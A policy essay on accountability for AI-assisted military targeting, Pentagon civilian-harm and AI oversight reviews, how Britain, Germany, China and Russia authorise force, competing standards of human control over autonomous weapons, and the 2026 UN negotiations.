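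Justice in Conflict notes that a commander or programmer is criminally liable only if they acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness, which are difficult to prove when a system behaves unpredictably. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) add in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* that complex systems can behave in ways nobody programmed, and that accountability has traditionally deterred people from causing harm. If officers expect to escape blame for a program's errors, they have less reason to look for them.

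The usual answer is that whoever fields a system is responsible for it. Filler points out that the law requires commanders to reasonably foresee the effects of using a weapon, and does not require the weapon itself to have intentions. A commander who uses a system in a setting where she cannot reliably understand how it will behave is acting unlawfully, and she is to blame for using it, whatever it does next.

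The reply works well against a commander who uses a new model in a city where it has never been tested. It works less well for a tested program with a known error rate. If the general knows that 5 percent of the recommendations are wrong, she can be almost certain that a list of a thousand includes some civilian buildings. But she does not know that the bakery is one of them, and a list compiled by people would also contain errors. It would be odd to call her a criminal for using the more accurate list. She is more clearly at fault if she knew about an easy check that would have caught many of the errors and did not order it.

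Filler also describes the chain of command as *morally* culpable, which is easier to establish than criminal guilt. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides mean different kinds of responsibility. The case for a gap is strongest in criminal law and weak for state responsibility, where a country answers for its forces even if no one identifies the guilty person.

Even in criminal law, the gap is older than AI and can arise without it. In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Doctors Without Borders in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew and the soldiers directing them had mistaken the hospital for another building. The military disciplined 16 people but charged none of them, on the grounds that the killings were unintentional. It disciplined no one after the mistaken strike in Kabul in August 2021.

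AI could still widen the gap by dividing one mistake among more people. In the bakery case, an engineer set the threshold, an analyst connected the heat data, the major trusted the score and the general set the pace. Each may have been only slightly careless.

Scharf and Bazzy would have judges adapt command responsibility by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". They prefer this to strict liability, which means guilt without proof of fault. The idea has some appeal because a commander who knows that a program keeps flagging bakeries as targets would have a duty to stop using it or have it fixed, just as she would have to restrain a violent sergeant. But a court would still have to decide what counts as a crime by a subordinate with no state of mind. Judges also generally may not extend criminal law by analogy, and the Rome Statute expressly forbids this for the definitions of its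 crimes. A new offense of recklessly using an unreliable targeting system would give officers clearer warning.

### Whether the Pentagon keeps the records and offices it needs

Commanders can answer for their systems only if someone can find out what happened. Two government reviews from 2026 suggest that the Pentagon often could not.

In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan on civilian harm, with 133 actions under 11 objectives to be finished by September 2025. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, reported in May that by February 2025 the Pentagon's components had mostly completed seven of the objectives and partly completed the other four. By the September deadline they had not fully completed any of the objectives.

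In February 2025 the acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army each proposed large cuts to the program. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the work had already stopped. An official at one combatant command said the command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and functions by March 2025. The Army stopped funding a civilian-harm database that would have recorded incidents in a standard form and had been on track to begin operating that October.

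The database might have mattered in the bakery case because it could have shown the general that her forces had hit bakeries before. The Intercept (2026) reports that the top American commander for the Iran war said on the day the review came out that the military had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals.

Another of the plan's unfinished actions was for the Joint Staff, which serves the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to standardize the words that operations and intelligence staff use for levels of certainty. The DoD Inspector General found that the Joint Staff's work did not meet the plan's intent, a finding the Joint Staff disputed. If two headquarters mean different things by "high confidence", an investigator will struggle to prove what an officer understood by an AI system's score of 91 percent.

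Federal law requires the Pentagon to have and follow a policy on civilian casualties. The inspector general concluded that the department "may not" be complying and recommended a plan to fix this. The under secretary for policy said reviews were under way but did not agree that such a plan was needed. Just Security says the review reveals actual violations of law and also notes concerns about the political independence of the inspector general's office. According to The Intercept, a former Pentagon official who had led harm assessments called the review a "whitewash" that understated the damage.

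Some of the trouble began before 2025, so restoring the money would not be enough. The steering committee did not assign lead offices for the actions until December 2024, and it relied on progress reports that an official called incomplete and inaccurate. Fourteen components had struggled to hire and train qualified people.

The second review is a Government Accountability Office (GAO) survey of ten Pentagon components, each of which described one use of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October, says the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), which gives the fullest account of the survey answers, nine components had set up, or begun to set up, oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had taken steps toward carrying out oversight. Six of the ten had identified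 risks in using the system in operations.

Ten projects are fewer than 3 percent of the total. Even if GAO had picked them at random, finding three whose staff did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. GAO did not claim that the sample represents the department. The survey also ended in August 2025, before Hegseth's January strategy put more emphasis on speed and before the Iran war. It is good evidence that some projects lacked a monitoring plan, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how many.

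The findings about central offices do not depend on the sample. The council where Pentagon components were supposed to resolve problems with responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and still had no charter. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that during that gap, four components had problems that joint discussion could have eased. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of work in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to write a charter and address the staff shortage in its responsible AI division, but KJZZ reports that it had done neither by 22 October.

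The principles behind this work are also hard to enforce. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," GAO's Alissa Czyz told NPR. If an officer ignored the memo, it is unclear whether a court-martial could punish her for neglecting a duty.

Members of Congress have challenged the Pentagon over civilian harm. Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leader at a hearing, "You are in violation of the law right now" (Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*). The Intercept (2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other lawmakers made a similar accusation in a July letter to Hegseth. Legislators can withhold money and demand documents, but they cannot obtain records that nobody kept.

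A useful record of the bakery strike would include the model, its confidence and the evidence that people checked. It would also show how long the major looked at the recommendation, what threshold was in force that day and who last changed it. The Cove also proposes that a named person flag any recommendation from a model that was recently updated or trained on data of unknown origin. The flag would not stop the strike, but it would require fuller documentation and could trigger a review afterward.

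Filler argues that such a trail supplies the evidence for holding a commander to account rather than absolving her. It could also clear her by showing that she made every check she reasonably could. The Pentagon would have to keep a working copy of the model as well as the paperwork. Without that copy, if the major said that the program misled her and the developer said that it would never have flagged a bakery, investigators could not rerun the program to see who was right.

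## How other governments place the decision to use force

A British prime minister may send forces into combat without a vote in Parliament, while a German chancellor needs one for almost any armed mission abroad. In China and Russia, the legislature has a formal role, but in practice one leader decides. These rules are much older than these governments' policies on AI in weapons, which mostly don't mention them.

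### Britain

In Britain, the power to use armed force formally belongs to the monarch. Ministers exercise it under the royal prerogative, a set of old powers that need no authority from Parliament. The prime minister usually decides with senior colleagues. The Chief of the Defence Staff then commands the operation, unlike the American Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who has no command authority over military forces.

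No British law requires Parliament to vote before military action, but a convention of consulting the House of Commons has developed since 2003, when Tony Blair asked it to approve the invasion of Iraq. In its 2011 Cabinet Manual, a guide to its own procedures, the government accepted that the Commons should have a chance to debate military action beforehand, except in an emergency. In August 2013 the Commons voted 285 to 272 against supporting strikes on Syria, and David Cameron dropped the plan. Two days later Barack Obama announced that he would ask Congress to authorize American strikes.

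Later prime ministers have relied on the emergency exception. Theresa May joined Donald Trump's 2018 strikes on Syrian chemical weapons sites without a vote, and Rishi Sunak did the same in January 2024 when British aircraft bombed the Houthis in Yemen. The convention did stop Cameron, but it is weak because the prime minister who wants to strike also decides whether there is an emergency.

Ministers sometimes decide whether to strike a single target. In August 2015 a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria, where the Commons had not approved military action. The defence secretary authorized the strike, and Prime Minister David Cameron told the Commons 17 days later.

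Only the prime minister can authorize the use of British nuclear weapons. Each new prime minister also writes a sealed letter to the commanders of the missile submarines, who open it if an attack has destroyed the government. The letter may reportedly tell a commander to retaliate, to hold back or to use his own judgment. The last option predelegates the decision almost entirely, and it would make little sense as an instruction to a machine.

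The Cove compares several phrases that British policy uses for the human role in military AI. The November 2024 version of the Ministry of Defence's internal AI rules calls for "appropriate human oversight". A broader 2022 policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, refers to "meaningful human control" achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". Under the 2022 policy, that involvement can be live supervision or limits that people set before the weapon starts. A British weapon may therefore choose its own targets if someone has set good enough limits. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons. The government declined, which makes it harder to judge whether a particular weapon complies with the policy.

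### Germany

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, gives command of the armed forces to the defense minister in peacetime and to the chancellor once parliament has declared that the country is under attack. In 1994 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government generally needs the approval of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, before it sends armed forces on an operation, although the Basic Law does not state this explicitly.

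A 2005 German law sets out how the government must ask the Bundestag to approve a military deployment. The request must state the mission, the area, the legal basis, the maximum number of soldiers, their capabilities, and the expected cost and duration. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it, and it can later recall the forces. In 2001, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder had to tie the deployment against terrorism to a vote of confidence in his government, which he won with two more votes than he needed.

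The German test also covers uncrewed forces better than the American one. Presidents have argued that strikes which endanger no Americans are not "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution. The German law applies when soldiers are involved in an armed operation, or are likely to be, even if they are in no danger. A crew that fires missiles from a control room in Germany would probably count as involved.

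Speed is a greater problem, because the government may act first and ask the Bundestag afterward when there is no time to wait. In 2015 the court ruled on a 2011 evacuation from Libya that had ended before the Bundestag could vote. It held that the government had to inform the members promptly but did not need their approval for an operation that was already over. The same rule would presumably apply to an automatic counterattack that lasted four minutes. Parliament could then control such a system only by refusing to buy it or by restricting it in advance, much as Ashley Deeks recommends to Congress.

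The Bundestag has used its control over purchases to delay the arming of drones. Germany leased Israeli Heron drones that could carry weapons, but the Social Democrats blocked the weapons in 2020, and the budget committee did not approve them until April 2022.

Germany states its policy on autonomous weapons in broader terms than the American directive does. In their coalition agreements of 2018 and 2021, the governing parties rejected weapons removed from human control and promised to work for a worldwide ban. In 2022 Germany, France and several other European countries proposed to outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. The word "completely" would limit the ban to very few weapons, since somebody normally launches the weapon. But the reference to a chain of command is unusual in this debate, because it raises the question of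 whether the human involved has any authority.

### China and Russia

China's constitution puts the Central Military Commission in charge of the armed forces and gives its chairman, Xi Jinping, overall responsibility. The Communist Party has its own commission with the same members, so the party's leader also commands the armed forces. The constitution also lets the National People's Congress, the legislature, decide questions of war and peace, but the legislature has never refused the leadership on such a question.

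China's legislature has given advance permission to use force against Taiwan. Under the Anti-Secession Law of 2005, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission are to decide on "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes, if events occur that would lead to secession, or if the chances of peaceful unification are exhausted. They must report to the legislature promptly but do not need its further approval. The third condition is so vague that it leaves nearly the whole decision to whoever applies the law.

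China has told the UN that it wants to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it describes as weapons that are lethal, have no human involvement at any point in their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed what people expected. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, as seems to be intended, the ban would cover almost nothing that an army would want to buy. Adding a timer that ends the mission would arguably be enough to exempt a weapon. China has also said that people should stay in control of weapons, and Xi joined Joe Biden in saying so about nuclear weapons, but China has published no rules comparable to Directive 3000.09.

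The Russian constitution makes the president supreme commander and requires him to get the consent of the Federation Council, the upper house, before using forces abroad. The council gave that consent unanimously on 22 February 2022, two days before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Its resolution left the number of troops, the area, the tasks and the duration to Vladimir Putin, whereas a German parliamentary mandate has to specify most of those things.

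Russia argues at the UN that existing law is sufficient and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Its papers mention limits on targets, time and area that resemble Western proposals, but only as options for the state to consider. No public Russian rule specifies which officer must approve the use of an autonomous weapon.

### Three standards for human involvement

Governments that want a common rule disagree about its central phrase. The most demanding proposal is "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. The phrase has no agreed definition, but its supporters generally mean that a person understands how the weapon works, has current information about the target and its surroundings, and can limit the attack and stop it. That would forbid weapons whose behavior nobody can predict and, on the strictest reading, any weapon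 that picks its own target.

The Cove reports that in September 2025, 42 states advocated this standard in a joint statement to the Group of Governmental Experts, the UN body that discusses autonomous weapons. *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (Stop Killer Robots, 2025) describes the same statement as a call to start negotiating on the basis of the group's draft. The figure is therefore better evidence of support for a treaty than of agreement on one phrase. The group's 2025 drafts used a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

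The American standard is "appropriate human judgment". It forbids designs that prevent commanders and operators from exercising judgment, but it does not ban any category of weapon. Australia has taken a similar position and has co-sponsored papers with the United States and Britain.

NATO adopted its principles for the military use of AI in October 2021 and revised them in July 2024. They require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and "clear human responsibility". Under a separate principle, people should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A government can comply with the responsibility principle by naming an officer who answers for the weapon. The principles are policy rather than a treaty, so members apply them through their own rules.

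The Cove calls the American, British and NATO wordings "siblings" because the same law of war applies under each. Commanders must distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions whichever phrase their government uses. But the choice of phrase still affects what engineers must build and what an officer must know before launching a weapon.

### A drone that hunts vehicles for an hour

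Suppose a brigade commander launches a drone to hunt enemy armored vehicles for one hour over a ten-kilometer square of farmland. The drone compares its camera images with stored ones and dives at the first good match. She has a radio link at launch, but the enemy may jam it at any moment. The operator of such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

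A strict supporter of meaningful human control would forbid the launch, because nobody judges whether this vehicle, in this place, is a lawful target. A more flexible supporter would ask who else is in the square and whether the commander can call the drone back. They might allow the launch if the farmland is empty and the software attacks only tanks. They would forbid it if the software also attacks pickup trucks, because farmers drive them too.

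The drone is probably acceptable under the American standard. It selects targets by type, so it is an autonomous weapon and needs the Pentagon's senior review. After that, the commander exercises her judgment when she chooses the square, the hour and the kind of vehicle. A jammed link does not disqualify the drone as long as it stops when the hour ends.

NATO's responsibility principle also allows it, since the commander issued the order. NATO's principle on deactivation is harder to satisfy under jamming, because the commander could not switch off a drone that began to dive at tractors.

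The standards differ most when circumstances change after launch. Forty minutes into the flight, a column of refugees on foot reaches a crossroads where an enemy armored carrier is parked. The drone correctly identifies the carrier and attacks it, killing thirty people around it. The target was lawful, but the harm to civilians was probably excessive. Meaningful human control would have required either someone watching who could stop the drone or a time limit short enough that the crossroads could not fill with civilians before it expired. Under the American standard, the test would be whether the commander used good judgment at launch, given the information she had. NATO's principle would hold her accountable for the deaths, which may encourage her to be careful but would not protect the refugees once the drone is in the air.

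Much of this disagreement disappears if the time is cut from an hour to ten minutes and the area to a one-kilometer square with no road through it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. Limits on time, area and type of target are the obvious restrictions, and a government can check them far more easily than whether control was "meaningful".

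Allies who share equipment may not get to choose which standard they follow. The Cove says that Australian commanders deployed with coalition partners work to whichever standard the partner has built into the targeting tool. In its example, a commander with 90 seconds to approve a strike asks her lawyer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" A country could sign a treaty requiring meaningful human control and still send its officers to use a drone designed under the American directive.

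### The UN talks and the votes

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its separate protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and one on autonomous weapons would be a natural addition. The parties decide by consensus, so any party can block a decision.

In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story published by Geo News. The text set out elements of a possible instrument but left open whether that instrument would be binding.

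The treaty's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and ran into the early hours of the 21st. Beforehand, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Halfway through the week, campaigners had counted 98 supporters, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by The Guardian, says that Russia dragged out the proceedings. Ukraine, which depends heavily on drones, was among the countries that supported a protocol or would accept one.

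The conference settled on a two-year mandate. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group will develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are fair, because governments have agreed for the first time to write an instrument, after more than a decade of discussing whether they should, but the states that prevented a binding mandate in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

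The General Assembly votes by majority, so it gives a better picture of how many countries want rules. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, has voted on autonomous weapons each autumn since 2023:

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | not reported |

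The early counts come from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* and Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). The full Assembly votes again later in the year. In early December 2026, its latest available count was from a year earlier, when it adopted *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions.

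The vote totals have barely changed, but the resolutions have become more demanding and some countries have changed sides. In 2023 the United States voted in favor, China abstained, and Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against. By October 2026 the resolution called for negotiations, and the United States voted against it with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

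A government can support human control and still vote against a resolution that calls for it. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records 118 votes for, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain and France voted no, although in 2022 they had jointly promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers dislike the Assembly telling them how to run their arsenals, even when it asks for something they have already promised.

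The majority could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, without the opponents. Governments did this with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks under the CCW had disappointed them. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could require a strict version of meaningful human control, but would not bind the countries most likely to field the weapons in large numbers.

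### How senior the human must be

None of the three standards specifies what rank the human must hold. The brigade commander could hand the controls to a private, and a human would still have exercised judgment before launch. An investigator could still identify that person afterward.

The law of war also mostly assigns duties without regard to rank. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that the United States has not joined, places the duty to verify targets on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". When Switzerland joined in 1982, it was concerned about the burden on junior officers and declared that this duty bound only commanders at battalion level or above. It withdrew that reservation in 2005. The duty now also binds a Swiss lieutenant who decides on an attack, which is sensible because civilians need as much protection from a lieutenant's decisions as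 from a general's.

Fixing a rank in a treaty would also be impractical, because armies are organized differently and some weapons leave much less time for a decision than others.

But these texts mostly cover how to conduct attacks in a war that has already begun. Suppose a sergeant releases the one-hour drone beside a ceasefire line, and it crosses the line and destroys another country's armored vehicle. She may have met every standard of human involvement and still have restarted a war. The UN Charter restricts when a state may use force but leaves it to national law to determine who decides for the state. In Britain, ministers decide, while in Germany parliament usually has to vote, which would happen too late in this case.

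The expert group could fill part of this gap before 2028 without asking governments to agree on a rank. A provision could require each state to specify in its own written rules who may activate each kind of autonomous weapon, and who must approve using one near a country with which that state is not at war. This requirement could reasonably be added to the 2022 European proposal's reference to a responsible chain of command. Russia and the United States would probably refuse to publish such rules, but they could adopt them and keep the details secret.
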